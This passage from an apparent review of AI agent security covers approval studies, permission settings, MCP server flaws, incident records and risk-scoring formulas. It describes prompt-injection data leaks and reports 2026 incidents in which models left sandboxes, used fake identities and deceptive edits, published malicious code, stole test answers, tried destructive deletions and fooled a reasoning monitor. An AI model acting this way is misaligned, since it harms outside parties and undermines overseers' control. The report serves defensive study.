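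Even with the short description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. Much of the difference is probably due to the set-up. The volunteers had no other work, answered only 12 requests and saw an unsafe request half the time. In a real deployment, nearly every request is harmless, so an approver has less reason to stay alert.

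Hossain and colleagues also let the software that tracks each file's history block actions by itself. With a small open-weight model as the agent, runs with an unsafe action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Attacks adapted to the tracking software raised the number of unsafe runs from 6 to 12. The software compares each action with the user's written restrictions, so it has the same dependence on stated limits that Yang and colleagues found.

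An approver's job is harder if the agent's own account is false. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete tasks with deliberately compromised agents, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those who got a single warning at the start, 8.6% had. The share was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. These differences are approximate because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes.

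The alerts helped most when checking was easy. In a web search task, they raised the share of participants who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50%. In an email task, where the agent leaked private information in a reply and deleted the evidence, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Technical professionals did no better than other participants. The study measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they stopped it, and people may stop fewer attacks than they notice.

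### Supervision and standing rules

Instead of answering an agent's requests, a person can watch it continuously. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing the user's data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others by watching recordings of it. Compared with people working alone, supervisors avoided the manipulation more often on 10 of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two.

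When the researchers tested Operator alone, it had stopped to ask its user for confirmation on five of the 16 designs. On those five, supervisors avoided the manipulation in 25% to 82% of cases, depending on the design, compared with more than 90% on each of the others. Operator was right to ask for help on these five, but they were also the designs on which people were least able to give it. Only about 11 people tried each design under each condition, so the individual rates are rough.

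Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and several admitted ignoring the other products on a page. A person who does this may miss information that would show the agent is making a mistake.

Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

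| How permissions worked | Overreaching actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| User approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model allowed some actions and the user decided the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| User set a standing rule for each type of action | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The standing rules decided few actions in advance, because people chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who reviewed every action. If fatigue alone explained approvals, the people who reviewed every action would have approved more, although 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Yan also recruited some participants directly into the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. Not every approval was a mistake, since a user may be glad to have the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

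### Approving plans instead of actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Plans arrive less often than permission requests and describe the work in terms of the user's goal. However, people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a detail, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful steps. No experiment covered here planted harmful steps in plans to measure that.

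Plan approval could help with the unstated limits that automated reviewers missed. A user who sees a plan to delete every old file in a range of tickets can tell the agent to delete only their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers, describes planning with the agent as a way to settle requirements early and make later oversight easier.

Approving a plan offers less protection against planted instructions, because the agent usually makes its plan before it reads the attacker's text. The email assistant might propose to read the budget messages, check the calendar and draft replies. The user would approve, and the agent would then find the instruction to send out the profit forecast in the first batch of mail. Developers may not notice when an agent departs from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites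 research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Checking again partway through would give the user a chance to catch the change. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed the agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred it. The experiment did not measure resistance to attacks. Software can block a planted instruction more directly by holding the agent to an approved plan, for example by refusing any tool the plan did not include. As with AgentDojo's tool filter, this defense fails when the attack needs only tools that the user's task already requires.

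## What deployed agents and incident records show

Usage data show which configurations people choose for their agents, while experiments test attacks on configurations chosen by researchers. Data from 2025 and 2026 show people giving agents longer runs and fewer approval steps. Incident records show how much damage an agent can do with the access it has, but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody has counted the agents at risk or the attacks they faced.

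### How much autonomy people give agents

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code and the public API that other companies use to build their own agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, so it timed how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. On the API, it could see only individual tool calls. It sampled 998,481 of these and had Claude classify each one.

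The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

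Turn length is only a loose measure of how many actions an agent chains together. A faster model takes the same steps in less time, and parallel subagents shorten a turn further. Turn length also doesn't measure how much text from untrusted sources the agent read, so a longer turn is not necessarily easier to exploit.

Users also used full auto-approval more often as they gained experience, from about 20% of the time among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often too, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets both changes as a move from approving actions to monitoring them.

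Monitoring protects less against data theft than against a long, visible mistake, because a single call can send a file before anyone reacts. The reasons people interrupted agents also don't suggest that they were watching for attacks. The most common were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

On the API, people were less involved in more complex tasks. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Anthropic checked the classifications and found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

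Only 0.8% of calls, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, but agents make many calls. If long tasks had the same mix of calls as short ones, a 100-call task would average 0.8 irreversible actions.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong. The risk score is closer to a measure of damage potential than of exploitability. Most calls scored low on risk, while autonomy varied widely. Among the groups of similar calls that Anthropic published, the highest average risk was 6.0, for building disguised backdoors that steal API keys. Anthropic believes many such calls came from security tests.

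One group of calls, which monitored email and alerted people to urgent messages, closely resembles the email assistant. These calls averaged 7.5 for autonomy and only 1.7 for risk. The low risk score makes sense for the action the owner intended, but because each call is scored on its own, it leaves out what else an attacker might make the agent do by planting instructions in one of those emails. Anthropic can't link separate API calls into sessions, so it could not rate the combinations of tools that matter most for data theft.

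All these data come from one developer's customers, and software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls. Agents in other fields may get either more or less supervision.

### What permission settings hide

By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, according to the August announcement in which Anthropic made auto mode the default. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

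Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without approval, and 49.5% of active command-line users had done so. Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent run any Python code it writes, which could delete files or send data out. Anthropic reports that 43% had rules of this kind and another 5% allowed every shell command, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of active users who had in effect given up approval for shell commands is about 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

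The name of a permission mode is a poor guide to how many approval steps remain. Suppose two developers both use the mode that asks before each command, but one has allowed all Python commands. A study that sorted sessions by mode would group the two together, even though that developer's agent can do almost anything through Python without asking.

The earlier study found auto-approval above 40% among experienced users, while the later figure of 25% covers all sessions and counts only the mode in which each session began. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that people became more cautious.

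With auto mode, a fall in human approvals no longer implies that fewer actions are checked. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code, so those commands go to the automated reviewer. At Gusto, a payroll company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one blocked action. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

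### What MCP servers add

Agents get many of their tools from public MCP servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 of these servers, looking for tools that could take in text from outsiders, read private data or send data out. A language model and human reviewers used the tools' descriptions to pick 5,666 candidates. The researchers then ran the candidates and confirmed that 1,062 tools, on 370 servers (27.2% of those examined), could do at least one of these things.

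Only two servers had all three abilities. The counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required outside accounts that the researchers could not easily get.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how quickly the danger grows as a user adds servers, where the danger is the chance that a randomly chosen set of servers has all three abilities. The estimate uses the breakdown by ability, which adds up to 368 servers, two fewer than the stated total.

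| Servers installed | Chance that together they have all three abilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 21% |

Ten servers chosen at random are about 145 times as likely as one to complete the set, but real users don't choose that way. Someone building an office assistant will probably choose mail, files and web search, and may complete the set with those three. Many agents also have built-in tools for reading files and running commands, so adding one server can complete the set.

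A complete set of tools makes data theft possible, but it doesn't determine how often an attack works. The researchers built ten chains of tools, nine across different servers and one within a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions in material the agent would read, switched off approvals and ran each chain ten times. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest it is hard to make a model use such unrelated tools together.

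The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of chain. Success rates ranged from 0% to 80% across the ten chains. On a single chain, which fetched a webpage, read a local file and sent an email, they ranged from 0% to 75% across models. The researchers tested that chain in several client programs with three wordings of the attack.

| Model | Successful attacks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
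| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |

An inventory of tools would have given the same result for all four agents. These tests used fixed attack text, so the zeros don't show that the first two models would resist an attacker who adapted.

### Weak code and servers that change

Servers also have ordinary programming flaws. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran code-scanning software on 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. The scanners found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). Missing authorisation checks were the most common weakness, making up 30.4% of the findings and affecting 154 servers.

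The scanners did not confirm that anyone could exploit these weaknesses. A missing authorisation check may matter far more on a server open to the internet than on one that only its owner can reach. Kumar and colleagues also left out how planted instructions affect the model, so their results cover flaws in the tools but not how easily an attacker could steer an agent to them.

A larger survey found far fewer problems. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the official public registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of the 14,353 whose source was available. The scanner flagged at least one issue in 15.2% of these and a serious issue in 11.1%.

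Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, and only 56% were real problems. The share was 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server. Correcting for these errors reduced the estimate for serious problems from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The most common serious problem was a server that accepted network connections without authentication.

The two studies used different scanners, looked for different weaknesses and examined different kinds of server, so the gap between 86% and 15% does not mean that popular servers are nearly six times as dangerous. Kraishan also found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of flaws. If a risk formula used either percentage as a probability of attack, its result would depend mostly on the scanner.

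Kraishan's scanner checked 14,353 servers and found none with obvious hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. The true share of servers with instructions it could recognise is therefore probably below 0.03%, or about four servers. Poisoned descriptions often worked in experiments, so their rarity here suggests that few attackers had used this method openly in the registry. However, the scanner could have missed better-disguised instructions.

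In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 MCP servers from six registries and scanned those from four of them. They found exploitable flaws in 833 servers and suspicious or vulnerable tool descriptions in 18. Dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the rate of exploitable flaws because the scan did not cover all the servers.

Li and Gao also describe how an attacker could take over a server that was harmless when its users installed it. An agent would then be running the attacker's tools even though its owner had changed nothing. Some setup examples on a public registry contained their owners' access tokens. Other listings pointed to GitHub names that the original owners had given up, which an attacker could register.

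Changes to installed servers are common, though most are probably harmless. Kraishan found that 51.1% of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed what they advertised. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the name and other identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes were rewritten descriptions.

In a more serious change, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry name but moved to a different internet host. Most had probably just changed hosting provider, but a user's software cannot tell such a move from a takeover because the protocol does not notify it of either.

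Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so checking a server only at installation gives limited assurance. Two agents with the same servers installed a month apart may have different attack surfaces. The registry does not store tool definitions, the text agents read when they choose tools, so the survey could not measure changes to them.

### Reports of damaged files

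*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national vulnerability database. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated exploits and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, then reviewed its output.

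Among the incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which is also shorthand for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory instead. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was partly or wholly permanent.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information. A few reports involved both. The researchers also blamed the model in 168 reports and the software around it in 218, so a missing or uninformative approval was often only one of several causes.

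In 28 of the reports, the model broke an instruction that had dropped out of its context when the software condensed a long session to save space. For example, a user might say at the start that certain files are off limits, and the agent might no longer have that rule several hours later. Longer chains could plausibly increase damage in this way even without an attacker. The study doesn't report how many long sessions passed without trouble, so it can't show how much the risk rises.

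Only 21 reports (7%) involved instructions planted in places such as project files, GitHub issues and webpages. Some of these attacks made an agent leak secrets or gave the attacker lasting access to the user's computer. Nearly all the other reports described mistakes, software flaws or gaps in the agent's restrictions.

### Eight cases from 2026

In July and August 2026, several developers and a government institute disclosed that agents had acted against real outside systems during tests. Anthropic also described harmful actions that its automated reviewer had stopped during everyday work. The table classifies eight of these cases by the conditions that matter for an attack. "Untrusted input" means the agent could read material that strangers can write.

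| Case | Outside attacker | Untrusted input | Private data | Outbound or destructive action | Approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 targets an open-source project | None | Open internet | None reported | Submitted malicious code and messaged real people | None for the agent, but a maintainer refused the code |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | None | Open internet | Credentials and database access gained during the run | Uploaded the package and entered a company's database | None |
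| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | None | Open internet | User data taken during the run | Downloaded data and deleted records | None |
| An internal research model enters outside accounts | None | Open internet | Accounts entered during the run | Broke in, then stopped | None |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks outside systems | None | Open internet | Not reported | Broke in | None reported |
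| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | None | Internet, after leaving a sandbox | Test answers taken during the run | Broke in | Not reported |
| Claude tries to publish an internal report | None | None reported | The report | Tried to upload it to a public site | Automated, which blocked it |
| Claude tries to shut down part of a computing cluster | None | None reported | None reported | Tried to stop and delete running jobs | Automated, which blocked it |

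The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the abilities of advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise across seven models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity only because data were leaving a test system through Tor, a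 network that hides where traffic comes from.

According to the report, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs of this exercise (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates allow only a rough comparison between the models, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used, so a single unusual run may have caused others. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution.

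The same agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. No outside attacker had hijacked it, but the instructions it planted could have hijacked someone else's agent.

The next four cases in the table happened in hacking exercises that one outside partner built for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, compared with 45 minutes for turns at the extreme of ordinary Claude Code use.

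In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

These cases show that an agent's tools and permissions are an incomplete measure of its risk. An inventory taken before the PyPI run would have listed internet access and the ability to run code, but not the security company's database, because the agent gained access to it during the run. An agent that can obtain new credentials may do more damage than its original permissions suggest.

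The rate of harmful actions also depended on the model. In a simulated copy of one exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although all three had a similar opportunity. The newer models always stated that the environment was simulated before they acted, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

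Anthropic also tested which checks would have stopped its three main incidents. The auto mode reviewer would have blocked two of them, and the cyber filters on one of Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the PyPI case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. This result supports the choice to hide an agent's explanations from the auto mode reviewer.

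TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test system, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to their test. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an outside company during a security test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers on GitHub.

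The last two cases in the table come from ordinary work inside Anthropic. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, another instance tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated reviewer blocked both. It also blocked a third action, which would have given full administrative control to someone who only needed to read billing records.

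None of the eight cases involved an outsider who planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about exploitability. They do set a lower limit on damage potential. If an agent can delete a company's records by mistake, an attacker who controlled it with the same access could delete them on purpose.

### Why incidents do not yet give rates

To compare two configurations, an analyst would need to know how many agents ran under each one, as well as how many incidents each produced:

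incident rate = incidents under a configuration ÷ tasks run under that configuration

For most incidents, nobody has published a figure for how much similar agents are used, though partial counts exist. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of 128,000 software projects use coding agents, or about 28,000 to 37,000 projects. In a separate study of coding expertise, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. None of these figures is broken down by the agents' tools, their permissions or the untrusted text they read.

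The file-damage study lacks a denominator, which can mislead readers about the risk of skipping approval. Users had let actions run without asking in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and 25% of Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks off. A reader might conclude from these similar shares that skipping approval hardly raises the risk.

That comparison isn't valid. The reports cover 13 products and end in March 2026, while the settings data cover one product in June. The 28% also includes only reports in which the researchers considered the lack of review a cause. And people may skip approval mostly on work where a mistake would do little harm, so similar incident rates could conceal a large effect.

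Even with good records, the incident rate depends on which transcripts an analyst counts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents covering six runs, or about one run in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents as serious. Measured against this larger set, the seven runs from the four incidents give a rate of about one in 69 million.

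The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the larger search included many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. The most useful denominator would be the number of runs in which the model had internet access, the filters were off and the task involved hacking. Anthropic's first search came closer to covering only those runs, but it missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the run behind the fourth incident.

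Selective reporting also skews incident records toward harms that users notice. A user who loses a home directory knows it at once and may complain in public, while one whose password leaks may never find out. In the file-damage study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where their awareness was known. In 8%, the affected user never noticed, and the case became public only because security researchers reported it.

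If deletions and silent leaks were equally common, but 20% of deletions and 1% of leaks led to a public report, the record would contain 20 deletions for every leak. The low share of reports that involve planted instructions is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Developers' disclosures are also selective, because companies decide which incidents and blocked actions to describe.

Calculating an attack success rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of incidents. A hundred successful thefts could come from 10,000 attempts at a 1% success rate or a million at 0.01%. Incidents could also double because attackers became twice as active, even if no agent's configuration changed. Benchmarks record every attempt but don't measure how often real attackers would make one.

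Developers could supply some of the missing numbers. Anthropic could use auto mode's scanner for tool results to count how often suspicious text reached an agent under each permission mode and how often a harmful action followed. It would have to estimate how many attacks the scanner missed, and compare users who had similar tools and did similar work. For agents that other companies build on its API, Anthropic cannot count even the number of tasks until it can link separate calls into sessions.

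## Formulas that turn a configuration into a risk score

Companies that run many agents have to decide which ones to review first. To help with this, several groups have published formulas that turn an agent's tools, autonomy and other properties into a score or a tier. Most rely on expert judgement and leave out how well the model resists attack. Their designers have not shown that attacks succeed more often against agents with higher scores, and different formulas can rank the same agents differently.

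### AIVSS

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on how hard it is to exploit and how much harm it could do. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has extended CVSS to agents with a system called AIVSS. Huang announced the current version, v0.8, in March 2026 (*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

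An assessor starts with the CVSS score of a particular flaw, then rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- the breadth and privilege of its tools
- reliance on natural-language instructions
- use of signals from its surroundings
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- switching between identities
- working with other agents
- changing its own code or settings

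The score then follows in two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier reflects how far attackers have got with the flaw, and the mitigation factor lowers the score for safeguards already in place. Spektion, a security company, gives an example with a CVSS score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7, a threat multiplier of 0.97 (someone has demonstrated an attack) and a mitigation factor of 0.83. The uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or 2.716. Adding it to the CVSS score gives 8.716, and multiplying by the mitigation factor gives a final score of 7.2, in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

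The uplift is a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so the scores of highly agentic systems cluster near 10. With all ten factors at 1 and the same threat multiplier, even a trivial flaw scores at least 9.7 before mitigation.

An earlier version, 0.5, averaged the two parts instead:

AIVSS v0.5 = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used this version to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. One threat, planted text that influences a purchase before the user signs it, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. Taking the agent's properties into account lowered the threat's final score to 7.2.

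They also scored the reuse of a signed payment authorisation, giving it 6.3 with a single shopping agent and 6.7 with several. The second score is higher because working with other agents raises the factor sum from 4 to 5. Putting the same inputs into the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3 and 9.4, though this conversion is approximate because the list of factors has changed slightly. Even so, switching formulas raises the score by about three points, from Medium to Critical, compared with less than half a point for using several agents.

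### The degree-of-autonomy score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents at financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- **I** is the worst harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10.
- **A** is its autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions).
- **T** is a weighted count of its tools, with a maximum of 20. A tool that only reads internal data counts 0.5, one that reads external data counts 1, one that makes reversible changes counts 2.5 and one that makes irreversible changes counts 5.

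The highest possible score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 go in the top tier and those below 15.2 go in the bottom tier.

The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One agent in the paper has 60 read-only tools, but with I = 2 and A = 1 it scores only 9.2. But the cap also makes forty tools that look up internal data count as much as four that make wire transfers, since both reach 20.

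Narayanan and Nagaraj also claim to prove that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier, which is wrong. The tool term adds at most 8 points, which cannot lift an agent from zero to 15.2 but can push it over a boundary it is already near. With I = 4 and A = 4, an agent without tools scores 9.6 and is in the bottom tier. Forty read-only tools bring it to 17.6, in the middle tier. Seven of the paper's 17 simulated agents would drop a tier if T were zero.

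### AURA

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score individual actions instead of whole deployments. A language model, with some human review, rates an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy and reversibility. It does this separately for each relevant context, such as an untrusted website. The final score is a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100:

score = 100 × Σ_d u_d (Σ_c p_cd × s_cd) ÷ Σ_d u_d

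Here s_cd is the rating on dimension d in context c, u_d is that dimension's weight, and p_cd is the share of that weight given to the context. The shares for each dimension add up to 1. Under the paper's sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 goes ahead automatically and one that scores above 60 goes to a person.

An average can hide one serious problem. Suppose emailing out the profit forecast rates 1.0 for privacy and 0.1 on four other dimensions, and all five have equal weight. The score is 28, so the email would go out without review. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread across dimensions, which would flag this case, but the sample thresholds use only the average.

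### The OpenClaw measure

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, define an attack surface for the OpenClaw agent that uses measured probabilities:

attack surface = Σ P_i × I_i × γ_i × λ_i

The sum runs over every exposed interface, such as a network port or a tool.

- **P_i** is the share of test attacks on the interface that succeed.
- **I_i** is the fraction of the system's resources, credentials and other objects that a successful attacker can reach.
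- **γ_i** is the attacker's gain in privilege, measured as privilege after the attack divided by privilege before it.
- **λ_i** is how long the weakness is likely to stay open.

All four are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

This is the only one of these formulas that directly accounts for the model's resistance to attack, because a more resistant model lowers P_i. But a list of tools and permissions isn't enough to calculate it, since someone has to attack every interface first.

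The privilege term is poorly suited to attacks that use planted instructions. An email assistant that leaks a forecast may use only permissions it already had, so its privilege ratio is 1. If the rescaling maps a ratio of 1 to zero, the leak adds nothing to the measured attack surface.

The formula for several agents also fails. When the system carries out any action that any agent proposes, the combined attack surface is 1 − Π(1 − attack surface of each agent). This works for probabilities, but each agent's attack surface is a sum that can exceed 1. Two agents with an attack surface of 2 each would have a combined attack surface of zero.

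Jamshidi and colleagues report no value for the sum, but they do report how often attacks succeeded in 800 trials with one agent and 800 with seven. When any agent could trigger an action, the rate rose from 24% with one agent to 86% with seven, close to the 85% given by the formula for independent tries. When at least half of the seven agents had to agree, the rate was 48%.

These figures are inconsistent. If attacks compromise each agent 24% of the time, an average of 1.68 of the seven agents are compromised per trial. But the two group results imply an average of at least 2.30, since four or more agents are compromised in 48% of trials and at least one in another 38%. Presumably the agents were easier to compromise in the group runs, or the experiments differed in some other way. The close match with the formula is therefore weak evidence that the agents failed independently.

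### TrustX ARC

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* sorts agents into three tiers. An assessor rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, whether its actions are reversible and how data can leave. An agent is placed in the top tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or has the highest autonomy level.

ARC in effect sets an agent's tier by its worst dimension. The framework also averages the ratings, which is meant to separate the low tier from the medium one, but the average never changes the result. It can reach the threshold of 1.5 only if some dimension scores at least 2, and that score already rules out the low tier.

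The paper's illustrative ratings put four of seven agent types in the top tier and none in the lowest. They mistakenly give payment agents a 1 for authority to act, although the rubric gives a 3 to any agent that can execute transactions. Correcting this would move payment agents from the medium tier to the top one. The paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective, and this error suggests that even the people who wrote a rubric can misapply it.

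### Scoring two email assistants

Suppose a company has two versions of the email assistant. One has 40 tools that look up internal data, including the user's mail, and can only show plain text to its user. The other has four tools that read mail, read files, send mail and permanently delete mail. Neither needs a person's approval to act. The table also includes the four-tool version with a person approving every action.

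These ratings are invented but follow the published rubrics. For the degree-of-autonomy score, I is 2 for the lookup assistant and 7 for the other. For AIVSS, all three have a CVSS score of 6.5, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation discount, but their factor sums are 2.5, 4.5 and 3.5.

| Version | T | Degree-of-autonomy score | AIVSS | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lookup tools, no approvals | 20 | 14.0 (bottom tier) | 7.3 (High) | Top tier |
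| Four tools, no approvals | 11 | 25.4 (middle tier) | 8.0 (High) | Top tier |
| Four tools, every action approved | 11 | 8.6 (bottom tier) | 7.7 (High) | Top tier |

Both numerical scores rank the four-tool assistant without approvals as the riskiest. The degree-of-autonomy score ranks the lookup assistant as riskier than the four-tool assistant with approvals, while AIVSS reverses that order. ARC cannot distinguish any of the three.

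The degree-of-autonomy ranking is hard to defend for data theft, because the approved assistant can send the forecast to an attacker whenever the user clicks "yes", while the lookup assistant can't send it at all. The formula lowers the score too much for approval. Changing A from 5 to 1 cuts I × A by 80%, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If approval cut I × A by 13.6% instead, the approved assistant would score 22.5, well above the lookup assistant.

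The tool term also ranks the assistants in the wrong order, with 20 for the harmless tools and 11 for the dangerous ones. The four-tool assistant scores higher in the second row only because someone judged its possible impact to be greater.

AIVSS produces a more plausible order, but all three scores fall in the High band, and OWASP advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. An assessor would probably give the assistants that can send mail a higher CVSS score. With a CVSS score of 8.3, the four-tool assistant without approvals would reach an AIVSS score of 9.0, which is Critical. Most of that separation would come from CVSS rather than the agent factors.

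### Weights and ranks

None of the weights come from attack data. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the cap of 20 for their simulation and note that real users would have to calibrate it. Satta Chiris and Mishra let users choose their own weights. AIVSS weights its ten factors equally, so an agent's score rises as much when nobody can trace its decisions as when it controls a company's cloud account. The risk-weighted tool count tested with RACG had the same problem.

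Most of the inputs to these formulas are ranks. An autonomy level of 4 is higher than a level of 2 but not necessarily twice as dangerous, so multiplying the level by impact has no clear meaning. OWASP warns that the gap between AIVSS scores of 5 and 6 may not equal the gap between 9 and 10, and tells users not to average scores. The same objection applies to the ratings that the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies.

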